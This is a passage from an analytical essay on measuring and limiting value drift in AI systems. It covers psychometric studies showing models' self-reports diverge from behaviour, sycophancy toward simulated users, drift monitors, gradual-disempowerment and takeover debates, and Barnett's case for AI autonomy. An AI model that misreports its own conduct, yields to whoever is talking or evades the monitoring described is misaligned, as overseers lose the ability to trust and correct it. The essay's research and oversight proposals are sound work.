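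A harder test is whether stated values predict actions. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models and 47 Americans a standard Schwartz questionnaire, then asked them to choose actions in dilemmas taken from Reddit. The correlation between stated values and chosen actions was 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. Each profile contains only ten values, so the difference means little. On this evidence, the questionnaire predicts models' choices poorly and people's choices not much better.

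Models' descriptions of their own conduct did worse in a test reported in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026). To rule out human personality terms as the problem, Contreras wrote 300 questions about chatbot habits, such as refusing too often or adding needless disclaimers. The models answered very consistently, but when 151 people rated samples of the models' writing, the ratings had an average correlation of only .09 with the self-descriptions. For caution, the trait on which the human ratings were most reliable, the correlation was −.14. Twenty-five models are too few to estimate any single correlation precisely, and the questions concern conduct more than values. The study does show that a model's self-descriptions can be consistent but inaccurate.

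Asking a model to reason first does not reliably bring its advice closer to the values it endorses. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) compared the values four models endorsed for a situation with the values in the advice they then wrote. On a measure where 1 is a perfect match and random labels score about 0.30, GPT-4o scored 0.45 when it answered immediately and 0.42 when it reasoned first. Reasoning also lowered the score in two other models, but raised it in Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-4o often mentioned achievement, power and stimulation in its reasoning and left them out of its advice.

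Questionnaires may also measure something other than the trait they name. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects from values to well-being. A single pattern accounted for 47% of the differences between models' scores. It partly reflected how readily a model claims to have feelings and bodily sensations, and partly whether it gives socially desirable answers. If an update trained a model to stop claiming feelings, its scores on many questionnaires could move together, and an evaluator might wrongly report a broad change in values.

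*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested models that played survey respondents and found that they used less of the rating scale than people do. This narrower range makes a questionnaire look more reliable because the answers are closer together. It also complicates the conversion to human SDs, since a half-point change may mean more from a respondent who rarely leaves the middle of the scale.

In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), models imitating particular people often reproduced how human answers to a personality questionnaire group together, though Qwen 3.5 Plus frequently did not. This supports using a questionnaire to test how well a model imitates someone, which is different from measuring the model's own expressed values. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) proposes a ranking task in which people and models sort 140 statements, placing a fixed number at each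 level of importance, so they can't rate everything highly or stay in the middle. The task removes differences in how respondents use a scale, but a model could still rank the statements one way and act another.

Measuring change is safer than comparing levels. If a model always rates benevolence half a point too high, subtracting its January score from its July score removes the error. This fails only if an update between the two measurements also changed how the model answers questionnaires, which can happen.

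Testing choices in realistic dilemmas would avoid some of these problems. When Huang and colleagues reworded the instructions, models' choices varied much less than their questionnaire answers. But the people in that study took the test only once, so the study gives no human rate of change. The yearly human rates come from questionnaires, which are a doubtful guide to what models do. For a better comparison, researchers would have to give people the same dilemmas again years later.

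### People who change separately and copies that change together

If 10,000 people each move by 0.18 SD in unrelated directions, their average moves by about 0.18 / √10,000 = 0.002 SD. But if a developer's update moves 10,000 copies of a model by 0.18 SD in the same direction, their average moves by 0.18 SD.

People's values don't change entirely independently, because people share recessions, fashions and aging. But much of the individual change still cancels out in the average. In the Dutch panel, the average for Millennials, the fastest-changing generation, moved by about 0.06 SD a year, and national averages in the World Values Survey have mostly moved by less than 0.02 SD a year. A model that changes at the rate of a typical individual therefore changes three times as fast as the Dutch Millennials' average and about nine times as fast as most national averages.

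Copies are not completely alike either, since each may keep its own notes. Suppose an update moves every copy by 0.10 SD, and each copy's notes move it by 0.15 SD in a direction of its own. A typical copy moves by √(0.10² + 0.15²) = 0.18 SD, the same as a Dutch adult, while the average of all copies moves by 0.10 SD. An evaluator who tested one copy could not tell how much of its change the others shared. Notes can also push copies in the same direction if the copies do similar work. Imas points out that a company with thousands of agents in different jobs is in effect running thousands of experiments on their attitudes, and a company with thousands in the same tedious job might see most of them shift together.

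Whether to compare an AI system with an individual or a population depends on what the system does. An agent that works for one family and learns from its own notes resembles an individual in how it changes. When a developer updates a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people, the change reaches all of them, so a population's rate of value change is the fairer comparison.

Models from different companies may also be alike. Huang and colleagues found that the values behind models' choices correlated at 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair of models, while correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Part of this contrast arises because most models answered tens of thousands of questions and each person only about 110, so chance affected the human profiles far more. Most pairs of models still correlated above 0.85 on the forty-item questionnaire, though the researchers averaged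 repeated runs here too. In Parikh's study, 27 of 44 models asked to pick a word answered "serendipity" at least once in four tries.

When ten companies' models have similar values on one date, it is risky to treat them as ten independent respondents, although the similarity doesn't prove that they will change together. *Plausible but Not Valid* found that the average of 37 models' answers matched human data worse than any single model's answers did, because averaging removed variation between respondents.

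### Whether a new release resembles ageing or a new generation

Training an existing model a little further resembles ageing in one respect, because the new version starts from what the old one had learned. A model trained from scratch on new data is more like a member of a younger generation that grew up in different conditions. Bosnjakovic's results loosely fit this distinction, since major versions differed from their predecessors in a consistent direction and minor ones did not. Companies' rankings also tended to persist across model generations, somewhat as habits persist in families.

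Human generations replace each other slowly, so a gap of 0.5 SD between them moves a society's average by less than 0.01 SD a year. A company, however, can move all its users to a new model in a day. If the new model differs from the old one by 0.5 SD, the values those users encounter change by the full 0.5 SD that day.

A release may have more in common with a change of staff, as when a new judge takes over a court. The position and the people who depend on it stay the same, but somebody else makes the decisions. Whether a difference of 0.5 SD seems large depends on which comparison one accepts:

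| If a release is like | Typical human difference |
|---|---|
| One person ageing by eight years | 0.5 SD |
| Millennials compared with Generation X, on stimulation | 0.6 SD |
| One randomly chosen person replacing another | 1.4 SD |

The first figure uses the Dutch estimate of lasting change. The second uses the 2008 gap in the growth model by Leijen and colleagues, though age may explain part of that gap. The third is √2, the typical difference between two unrelated people when the SD is 1. A company could therefore make almost any change look modest by describing its release as a successor. None of the three comparisons fits well, because no person or generation takes over millions of conversations overnight.

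Researchers comparing two generations of people can question both while they are alive. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3, but Grok 3 can no longer be queried. If refusals count as neutral answers, with a score of 5, the average moved only from 5.10 to 4.72. That average does not show that Grok 4.3 answered different users than Grok 3 did, or that it stopped adjusting its answers to suit liberals but still did so for conservatives. The audit could not establish from outside whether xAI, which makes Grok, had intended this.

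## Whether a human rate can justify a standard for AI

An evaluator who has settled the units, timescale and comparison group might find that an AI system's values change as fast as a typical adult's. Whether that should reassure anyone depends on whether people's reasons for accepting such change in one another also apply to AI systems.

### The case for a human standard

People tolerate a fair amount of value change in one another. At the rate estimated from the Dutch panel, a typical adult's position on a value moves by about 0.6 between-person SD in twelve years, yet people take out thirty-year mortgages together, raise children and go into business with one another. Many institutions also allow for change. Voters can dismiss a politician every few years, boards review their directors, and anyone can rewrite a will. At the estimated rate, a politician's position on a value could move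 by about 0.36 SD during a four-year term. If an AI system's values change no faster than the human rate, people who rely on it could take similar precautions at similar intervals.

The standard also fits the forum commenter's view that a person can change too much or too little. A friend who adopts a new creed every week is hard to rely on, because he may no longer care about a promise he made a few days ago. Someone who has the same values at eighty as he had at twelve has probably ignored a lot of evidence. A human standard would count both as faults without requiring people to agree first on which values are correct. It would also stop a developer from choosing a limit just because its own system already meets it.

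People tolerate change in one another partly because they can't prevent it. Keeping an adult's values fixed would take censorship or brainwashing, and even then private conversation and reflection would be hard to control. A developer can prevent most lasting change in a released model by leaving its weights unchanged and not letting it keep notes. Human tolerance is therefore poor evidence that people would choose this much change if they could have less, though it is better evidence that a society can survive that much change.

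### Common change and acceptable change

A change can be common among people without being acceptable, even in people. In the Dutch panel, benevolence fell among older participants. That would not justify letting an AI system that advises patients care a little less about them each year, even if its benevolence fell no faster than the participants' did.

People may not have accepted past changes in any strong sense, either. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that if people had really understood what changes were coming, most would probably have voted against most of them. His point is that such votes would have stopped progress. But if he is right, the fact that people lived through a change doesn't show that they agreed to it.

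The best defense of the human rate treats it as a record of experience, not as a morally approved rate. Courts similarly treat the usual practice in a trade as evidence of reasonable care, which other evidence can outweigh. Families and governments have kept working while their members' values changed at the human rate, and nobody has experience of a society whose advisers' values change ten times as fast. This is a reasonable argument for treating faster change as a warning sign, but not for permitting all change within the human rate, because people came to regret many changes that happened at that rate.

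### Mortality, diversity and limited power

The human record also comes from people who die, differ from one another and seldom have much power. A judge who grows harsher will eventually retire, and until then other judges hear the appeals. If the Dutch rate held for a forty-year career, far longer than the panel ran, the typical change would be about 1 SD, and the judge's successor would not have gone through that drift. An AI system need not retire, and one update can change all its copies together, so death and disagreement might not limit the effects of a change in its values as they do for people.

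Human values also matter less when the people who hold them depend on others. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, 2025) argues that states and economies serve human interests partly because they need human participation. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers can't ignore them completely, whatever its ministers come to value. If AI systems do most of the work, that restraint weakens. This weakening could reinforce itself, because economic power shapes culture and politics, which then affect the economy. It could also become effectively irreversible.

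A defender of the standard can answer that these are facts about how people use AI systems, and people can change them. Developers have already replaced most of the models in the experiments described earlier, much sooner than a court replaces its judges. An operator can also limit a system's authority, use models from several companies, or restore an earlier version of a model, though nobody can restore an earlier version of a judge. People already adjust their tolerance according to how much power a person has. Many countries, for example, limit how long a president may serve.

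This reply justifies the standard only for some systems. A human rate may be a fair standard for an assistant that a family can stop using, but it may allow far too much change in a system that decides benefit claims for a whole country.

### Direction and cause

Suppose a developer discovers that its model gives less careful medical advice to people with foreign names, and corrects the fault with one update that moves the model's universalism score by 0.5 SD in a day. Another company's model moves away from benevolence by 0.1 SD a year because colder answers shorten conversations and save money. A limit of 0.18 SD a year would make the first developer spread its correction over almost three years but would let the second company continue this change indefinitely.

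A speed limit is defensible partly because people often disagree about which direction of change is better and can't see what caused a change. Support for teaching children obedience has fallen in Australia and risen in Pakistan, so a rule about direction would mean favouring one country's view over the other's. People in both countries could still agree on how far a score had moved. A developer can also be wrong about what counts as a correction, and a fast change leaves less time to discover a mistake.

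The point about mistakes is a good one, but a limit on the speed of value change protects whatever values the system had at the start, including the bad ones, and so favours the people who chose them. Exempting announced corrections would help, but an evaluator would then have to find out what caused each change, and once the cause is known, the speed matters less.

### The same speed towards a different place

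People still need food, sleep, safety and company however much their values change. These shared needs may keep human values within a familiar range, but an AI system doesn't have them. Two systems could therefore change equally fast and end up with very different values.

The Dutch estimate gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. The calculation is based on the assumption that the spread between people stays the same from year to year. Because individuals keep changing, the spread can stay the same only if people far from the average tend to move back toward it a little. Someone 1 SD above average on security should be about 0.98 SD above it a year later. An AI system might take yearly steps of the same size (0.184 SD before rounding) without this tendency to move back. The table shows the typical distance from the starting point in each case.

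| Years of change | With a pull towards the average | With no pull |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.56 SD | 0.58 SD |
| 100 | 1.3 SD | 1.8 SD |
| 400 | 1.4 SD | 3.7 SD |

With the pull, the distance levels off at 1.4 SD, the typical difference between two strangers, but without it the distance keeps growing. A system with frequent updates could quickly go through 400 years' worth of human change. After ten years' worth, an evaluator who measured only speed could not tell the two cases apart. The pull is an inference that twelve years of data can't confirm, and conformity might explain it just as well as shared needs do.

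The usual reply is that AI systems start from human culture and data. Hanson suggests in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* that AI systems are inheriting almost everything they can from human culture, and that DNA was only ever a temporary way of passing on behaviour. Matthew Barnett, a frequent critic of arguments for AI risk, makes a similar point in 2024 posts collected in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*. Barnett expects even AI systems that don't share human preferences to share most human social and moral concepts, because developers train them on human data.

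A starting point shared with people doesn't ensure that an AI system's values stay close to theirs. A system can retain the concept of cruelty while losing any tendency to avoid it. Training data may help keep a system's values close to people's, since the models that Bhatia and colleagues trained moved quickly towards the stances in their data. This would work for as long as the data reflected what people value, which is less certain if models increasingly learn from other models' answers.

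### A benchmark that moves with AI

People who consult an AI system every day may take on some of its values. *AI Models Inherently Alter "Human Values"* argues that this is a structural problem for every method of aligning AI with human values, because a model's mistakes influence what people think and write, and their writing then becomes training data for later models. The essay adds that people associate AI with science and technology, which gives a single model unprecedented influence over their values.

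The effect on a human benchmark could be large. Take an invented population whose average on some value moves by 0.06 SD a year without AI, as the Dutch Millennials' average did on stimulation. These people also take on half of any shift in the AI systems they use. A developer allows its system to change as fast as people did at the last measurement, and the system uses the full allowance in the same direction. In the first year with AI, people move by 0.06 + 0.03 = 0.09 SD. That becomes the new allowance, so the next year they move by 0.06 + 0.045 = 0.105 SD, and so on. If b is the rate without AI and k is the share of the system's shift that people take on, the human rate approaches

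b / (1 − k)

The rate rises from 0.06 SD a year to 0.12 if k is 0.5, and to 0.6 if k is 0.9. At each step, the system would be changing no faster than people most recently had.

Nobody knows the real value of k. Eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly tried to persuade its users hardly moved their opinions on one economic policy, which suggests that k is low, but years of daily advice on many subjects might have more effect.

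Evaluators can avoid the spiral by using rates from before chatbots became common. Such rates are already available, since the Dutch data end in 2020 and the German data in 2017. However, the benchmark would gradually go out of date, and keeping it fixed would not protect users. A system could stay within a limit based on data from 2020 and still lead its users to values they would not have chosen.

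Influence on people's values is not always bad. Schools influence them deliberately, and industrial work changed them without anyone planning it. Anyone who objects to an AI system's influence has to explain what is wrong with the way the system exerts it, and the rate at which values change can't show that.

### The case against fixed values

Even given the five objections to a human rate, allowing no change at all would be risky because it would preserve the mistakes in today's values. If a developer had matched a model to American public opinion in 1990 and never allowed it to change, the model would still classify sexual relations between two adults of the same sex as always wrong.

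Current values probably contain errors that most people don't yet recognize. Barnett's example is factory farming. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue that humanity's moral record suggests aligning AI with human preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one. They also discuss evolutionary debunking arguments, which hold that natural selection shaped at least some of our values in a way that gives us reason to doubt them. For example, if people favour relatives over strangers because doing so helped their genes spread, the feeling is weak evidence that relatives matter more. The possibility of such errors also weakens the appeal to shared needs, because the needs that keep human values familiar might preserve some of their errors.

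One proposed remedy is to let AI systems improve their own values. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues for building AI systems that explicitly consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. The blogger would give such systems most high-stakes decisions once they are aligned, coherent and well tested, and considers this much better than locking in current values.

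Much of the argument depends on these conditions. A system that changes its priorities after hearing a good argument may look the same from outside as one that gives in to whoever is talking, and models have adopted simulated users' political positions within five turns. A human rate would also fit badly with real reflection. A sound argument can justify a large change in an afternoon, and a system that had accepted it would have no reason to spread that change over ten years.

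A ban on drift also does not have to fix values permanently. If a developer stops its system from changing on its own but revises it every year after public discussion, moral progress can continue, with people making the decisions. In 1990, such a system would have given an outdated answer for some years and then a better one. The greater danger is that a fixed system holds its users back. If people take on part of an AI system's values, a system that never changes will slow their own change, just as a drifting one speeds it up. In *The Value Change Problem*, a series of posts, Ammann therefore gives AI alignment the two tasks of ensuring that AI systems neither cause illegitimate value change nor prevent legitimate change in people and societies.

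Some people favour caution because it keeps options open. Barnett objects that, by this reasoning, people should also have delayed the industrial revolution and much social and moral progress. Another participant in the thread replied that caution can be the right attitude beforehand even if the change turns out well. That seems correct, but it doesn't settle how much caution is justified. A brief pause before an update only delays its benefits slightly, while a permanent ban on change could prevent large improvements.

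### Drift as the normal course of history

Hanson objects to the hope of keeping later values close to ours at all, writing that "our default future was never going to be aligned". *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* assumes that human culture is very plastic, that over the past 100,000 years cultures have changed at rates that roughly follow technological and economic change, and that those rates will increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If all this is right, our descendants will soon have very different values with or without AI.

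The third assumption would also undermine a human benchmark. National averages in the World Values Survey have mostly moved by less than 0.02 SD a year. Fifty times that rate could be as much as 1 SD a year, which is more than a typical Dutch adult's values moved in twelve years. A standard tied to the human rate at the time would then allow AI systems to change just as fast. The forecast is speculative, although *Cultural Churn* tentatively supports a link between faster development and faster value change.

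Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, applies the same thinking to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In Hanson's summary, they argue that knowing how a mind was trained reveals little about what it will want in new circumstances, so we can't predict what powerful AI systems will want, and that most of the things they might want would lead them to kill us. Hanson objects that this argument would apply to any descendants changed by selection or training, including human ones. Some people reply that AI might change faster, but Hanson expects human culture to change quickly too, and doubts that clock time matters compared with the rate at which creatures experience events.

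Clock time matters to the people affected, who have to notice a change and respond to it. But Hanson has a good case against treating AI drift as unique. *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* reconstructs his challenge to people who fear future AI systems more than future humans. They expect AI systems to be more likely to kill people, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless. Hanson denies both. Anyone who disagrees should be able to explain how AI systems differ from future humans. Two possible differences are the lack of shared needs and the power to change many copies at once.

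It also matters whether training makes later values predictable. In a reply to Hanson's post, Falk Lieder argued that a taste for ice cream was foreseeable. Evolution gave animals simple detectors for useful things such as energy-rich food, and a new product with the same features will set them off. If AI systems fail in similar ways, developers could predict some of the failures. Erich Grunewald answered that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess or monasticism in this way. Both may be right, in which case developers could foresee some of the directions in which a system might drift but not others.

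Even if human and AI drift are alike, both may be unacceptable. Someone appalled that their great-grandchildren might have monstrous values has a reason to want more influence over both. A comment on *Robin Hanson and I Talk About AI Risk* caricatures Hanson's view as the claim that we should be fairly relaxed about robots murdering us within a decade, since future humans won't keep our values either. A commenter points out that Hanson expects AI systems to start out somewhat human-like and to keep many human traits. The caricature is unfair to Hanson, but it does show that disapproving of our successors' values is different from being killed by them, since people can disapprove and still live out their lives in peace. Hanson hopes that older minds could retire on their investments, but admits that nothing guarantees it.

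Barnett puts more weight on how AI systems gain power. Barnett calls the preference for human values over AI values "largely arbitrary and baseless" from an impartial point of view, and would respect an advanced AI system's autonomy much as one respects people one strongly disagrees with. In a comment on *Gradual Disempowerment*, Barnett compares humans to the aristocracy, which lost influence through the industrial revolution, a change few people now regret. In other comments, Barnett objects to AI systems seizing power by force, but has far fewer objections if they gain it gradually through legal rights and voluntary trade.

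The aristocracy is a comforting precedent partly because the people who gained power were human. They had the same needs as the aristocrats, and many of the aristocrats' descendants joined them. It is also unclear how voluntary a gradual transfer would be. A firm that hands its decisions to AI systems because its competitors have done so is acting legally but has little choice. Barnett's distinction between force and consent would still hold despite these doubts, but it does not depend on how fast the transfer happens.

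### Judging how a change came about

Ammann also judges value change by its process. After a change, a person evaluates things differently, so it is unclear whose standards we should use to judge whether the new values are better. We can still ask how the change happened. Ammann borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it often describes how a government gained and uses power, whatever one thinks of its policies.

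Ammann imagines three people who come to love jazz. Daniel is bored by it but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely until he appreciates it. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommendation algorithm supplies a stream of videos, and is obsessed with it a few weeks later. All three end up with the same value, perhaps at about the same speed. Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate, Elsa's illegitimate and Finley's somewhere in between. Legitimacy depends on how far the person directed the process, and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

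Daniel's case draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard's account of aspiration. A person who wants to acquire a value can't yet fully appreciate the reasons for it. Callard argues that they can act on a partial grasp of those reasons, which she calls proleptic reasons, and that acquiring new values can therefore be rational. On Ammann's reading, the philosopher L. A. Paul is less optimistic and thinks rational choice can't justify some life-changing experiences.

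Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, explains why it doesn't work to simply ask people afterwards whether they are glad they changed. In one example, a man is dead set against adopting a child until his government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to make him agree. He comes to love the child so much that he is happy when he learns what the government did. The government's influence therefore passes the test proposed by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, which is whether people approve of the influence by their own lights. But he approves only because the influence worked, as Pettigrew (2022) also points out in *Nudging for changing selves*.

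The problem is worse for AI systems. Training that changes a model's expressed values will usually also change its answer to whether the new values are good. Asking the earlier version doesn't help much, because its answers will tend to favour its own values.

For such choices, Pettigrew prefers to treat a person as a series of selves and take a weighted average of how much each self values each option. Suppose the man's present self gives a childless life 8 points and parenthood 4, and the self he would become gives them 3 and 9. With equal weights, parenthood scores higher, 6.5 to 5.5. If the present self gets 70% of the weight, a childless life scores higher, 6.5 to 5.5. The method makes the disagreement explicit, but the result depends on the weights, and Pettigrew leaves open how to choose them. The weights would be even harder to justify for an AI system, because a developer can create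 as many later versions as it likes, and the people the system serves have at least as much at stake as any version of it.

Pettigrew also describes the opposite error. On one theory of rational choice, a person should pick the plan that best fits their present values and follow it exactly. Someone who planned their whole life this way could never act on a new value, and Pettigrew asks why "the dead hand of the past" should have such a tight grip. A developer that treats one approved version of its system as permanently correct makes the same error.

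Judging by process also has drawbacks, which Ammann accepts. A reader suggested that some changes are good even though nobody can stop them halfway, just as turning round in the middle of a hanging bridge can be more dangerous than going on. Ammann saw the appeal of this but doubted that we can know what a wiser version of a person would approve of. Ammann's test would also forbid pressing a button that magically made everyone in the world peaceful, unless the button worked through a process that was legitimate for everyone involved. Ammann would rather lose such benefits than allow people to change others' values without those others having control over the change.

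In some respects, the process questions are easier to answer for AI systems than for people. A developer can record who decided on an update, why, and which data they used. The shift on immigration that Bhatia and colleagues produced with ordinary training data would do badly on such a review because nobody had chosen it. A developer can also usually restore an old version, although Tallam found that notes can preserve part of a shift.

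Consent is harder to obtain, because it is doubtful whether a model can give it, and users who accept a software update have rarely agreed to a change in their AI adviser's values. The best available substitute may be for the developer to tell users about a change in advance and let them keep the old version for a time.

### What a rate can add

Speed still matters to the process because Ammann's test requires that somebody can slow or stop a change, which takes time. If a company needs three months to detect and reverse a shift, it can control a change that takes two years but not one that is over in a week. This is a reason to limit speed, but the limit depends on how quickly the people in charge can respond. The human rate is useful only as evidence of what existing institutions can handle, and a company that tests its system every day may be able to handle faster change.

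Evaluators can also use a human rate to decide which shifts to investigate first. Model weights are almost impossible to interpret, so evaluators will often know that a score has changed but not why. If an unexplained shift is as large in a month as a person's would be in ten years, they should investigate it before one that is no faster than a person's. The slower shift needs an explanation too, because a system can become more cruel at any speed.

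Human rates give no reason to require a minimum amount of change, even though the forum commenter saw fault in a person who never changes. The man with the same values at eighty as at twelve seems at fault because we assume he ignored good reasons to change. If he had thought hard about those reasons at thirty and at fifty and found them weak, his stability would not be a fault. The friend with a new creed every week also fails to respond to reasons, since he can hardly have had a good one each time. We can't tell from a measured rate whether a person or an AI system responds to reasons.

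## Writing a tolerance for a system that keeps learning

A developer who wants to use a human rate of value change as a standard needs a tolerance, a limit on change that triggers action when a system exceeds it. If the limit is "no more than 0.06 SD a year", the developer also needs to specify which version to measure from, which values to measure, and what to do if the result is 0.08.

### The parts of the rule

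Suppose a company trains its general-purpose assistant on new data every month and releases each update to all users at once. The table shows a possible tolerance for the assistant, with limits in between-person standard deviations (SDs). The yearly limit of 0.06 SD is close to the fastest change in a group average in the Dutch panel, and the other settings are invented.

| Part | Setting |
|---|---|
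| Reference version | The version the company approved in January, kept in working order |
| Measured values | Schwartz's ten values, each scored separately |
| Limit on speed | 0.06 SD between any two versions released within twelve months of each other |
| Limit on total change | 0.15 SD from the reference version |
| Direction | Benevolence and universalism may fall by only 0.03 SD from the reference version |
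| Fixed commitments | The assistant does not conceal a known danger from a user or hide its actions from the company |
| Response | The company holds the update back and reviews it, or restores the previous version if the update is already in use |

The reference version gives every later measurement the same starting point. The company has to keep it running, because evaluators will think of new questions and want to ask the old version too. The company also needs a rule for replacing it. If each January's release automatically became the new reference, the assistant's values could move 0.06 SD every year, and 0.6 SD in ten years, without passing a limit. A new reference version should need its own approval, based partly on a comparison with the first one.

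Scoring the values separately matters because a combined score can hide a large change in one of them. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, proposes a combined measure for capabilities. It measures how far a modified model has moved from the original by adding up the absolute differences between the two models' scores on each capability. One advantage is that successive changes add up exactly to the total change, as long as each capability keeps moving in the same direction.

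For values, the sum can hide a large change in one of them. It is 0.3 SD if ten values each move by 0.03 SD, and also if one value moves by 0.3 SD, five times the yearly limit, while the rest stay the same. Limits on each value distinguish the two cases, and the company could add a limit on the sum to catch a broad shift made of small changes.

Averages can also stay the same while individual answers change. If the January and July versions both choose the more caring response in 80% of dilemmas, their answers might match on every dilemma or differ on as many as 40% of them. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a statistic that compares two models answer by answer, but it requires correct answers, which value dilemmas don't have. The company can instead report how often the two versions' answers differ, alongside how often the January version's answers differ when it is given the same dilemma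 twice.

The limits on speed and total change detect different problems. If an assistant's value shifts steadily by 0.06 SD a year, it never exceeds the speed limit but reaches the limit on total change after two and a half years. A single update of 0.10 SD is too fast, even though the total change is allowed. Because the speed limit applies to any two versions within a year of each other, it also detects a value that jumps and then returns.

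Separate limits for each direction let the company treat a fall in benevolence as more serious than a rise. They also allow deliberate corrections. Before training, the company can state which value it intends to change, in which direction and by how much. It can then release the update only if that value ends up near its target and the others stay within their limits. Someone outside the training team should approve these exceptions, or the company could exceed any limit by announcing the change first.

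Fixed commitments need a different kind of test, one that checks whether the assistant ever breaks them, regardless of what the reference version did. No test can show that it never will. If evaluators find no failures in n independent trials, the true failure rate is probably below about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Three thousand trials without a failure therefore show only that the assistant probably fails less than once in a thousand times. If a million conversations a day tested the commitment, there could still be hundreds of failures daily.

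The company should also choose its response in advance and keep false alarms rare, because people stop reacting to an alarm that is usually wrong. *Moral Anchor System* (Ravindran, 2025) proposes software that monitors an agent's values, forecasts drift and alerts a person who can overrule the agent. In tests on a simple learning program in a five-by-five maze, the software flagged 64% to 73% of the steps on which the program had drifted and 55% to 59% of the steps on which it had not. At those rates, if the program had drifted on one step in twenty, about 94% of the alarms would be false. The abstract reports a false-alarm rate of 8% after adaptation, but no average in the results table is close to that.

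The software raises its alarm threshold after a reviewer dismisses three alerts in a row. This prevents some false alarms, but a busy reviewer can also raise the threshold without meaning to. A company that wants a higher threshold should have to approve it openly, as it would a new reference version.

### How many answers a monthly test needs

A limit of 0.06 SD a year allows an average of 0.005 SD per monthly update. Such a small change is hard to detect, because a model's answers vary even when nothing about the model has changed. The number of answers an evaluator needs from each version is

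n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ / δ)² = 15.68 × (σ / δ)²

Here δ is the change to detect and σ is the standard deviation of one version's answers. The 1.96 comes from accepting a false alarm in 5% of tests when nothing has changed. The 0.84 comes from wanting 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a change of size δ if it has happened.

If a version's answers vary as much as people's do, σ is 1 between-person SD. Detecting a change of 0.06 SD then takes 15.68 / 0.06², or about 4,400 answers per version. Detecting a change one-twelfth that size, 0.005 SD, takes 144 times as many answers (15.68 / 0.005², or about 627,000 per version).

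The table shows what happens if every update moves a value by 0.005 SD in the same direction. The last column gives the chance of detecting the change by comparing 4,400 answers from the updated version with 4,400 from the reference version.

| Months since the reference version | Total change | Answers needed per version for 80% power | Chance of detection with 4,400 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 SD | 627,000 | 6% |
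| 3 | 0.015 SD | 69,700 | 11% |
| 6 | 0.03 SD | 17,400 | 29% |
| 12 | 0.06 SD | 4,400 | 80% |
| 24 | 0.12 SD | 1,100 | Over 99% |

An evaluator who compares each version only with the previous one is always in the situation described in the first row. The test has a 6% chance of detecting each update, compared with a false-alarm rate of 5%. After five years, the assistant would be 0.3 SD from where it started, and the test results would look almost the same as if its values had not changed. The company should therefore measure change from the reference version. Comparing with the previous version still helps identify which update caused a sudden jump.

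A large developer could probably afford 627,000 short answers, but they might not help much. With a forty-item questionnaire, the evaluator would have to ask each item more than 15,000 times. That would give a very precise average for those forty items, but another forty items meant to measure the same value could easily show a shift that differed by more than 0.005 SD. Waiting for the change to accumulate avoids the need for this precision.

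Detecting a change takes fewer answers if a model varies less than people do. In the experiment on repetitive work, the spread between runs was roughly 0.5 points, compared with about 1.2 points between people on a similar questionnaire. At that ratio, detecting a change of 0.06 SD would take about 760 answers, and detecting one of 0.005 SD would take about 109,000.

Testing many values raises the required number of answers further. Ten values tested every month make 120 tests a year, so a 5% false-alarm rate per test would produce about six false alarms a year in an assistant that never changed. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year to about 5%, the evaluator can replace 1.96 in the formula with 3.53. Detecting 0.06 SD then takes about 10,600 answers per version.

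Detecting a change also doesn't show that it exceeds the limit. With 4,400 answers per version, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.042 SD either side of the measured change, so if the measured change is 0.05 SD, the true change could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.09 SD. The company has to decide beforehand who has the burden of proof. If reviewers must prove a breach, they can't stop an update until the measured change exceeds about 0.10 SD. If the company must prove that the assistant is within the limit, any measured change above about 0.02 SD stops the update.

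The stricter rule seems right for an assistant with millions of users, but it would be unworkable with 4,400 answers, because a value that had not moved would fail about 40% of the time. With 20,000 answers per version, the interval narrows to about 0.02 SD either side, and an unchanged value would almost always pass.

### When the change is in the notes

If every copy receives the same weight update, an evaluator can measure its effect by testing one copy. If copies also keep notes, testing one isn't enough, because each copy has its own history. One copy may have spent the year helping a user with poetry while another handled complaints, and testing a fresh copy won't show whether either one's values have changed.

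The tolerance therefore has to apply to the whole running system. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that a chatbot that remembers facts about its user has not changed as a model, because the memory only changes the text the model receives, but they accept that the system around the model may have changed. A rule that limited change only in "the model" might not cover any drift that comes through saved notes.

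To find out where a shift comes from, an evaluator can test the current weights twice, with a copy's notes and without them. Suppose that without the notes, benevolence is 0.02 SD below the reference version, and with them it is 0.09 SD below. The notes then account for 0.07 SD, and deleting them should remove that part of the shift. The evaluator should run the test on a duplicate and discard the duplicate afterwards, so the questionnaire doesn't end up in the notes.

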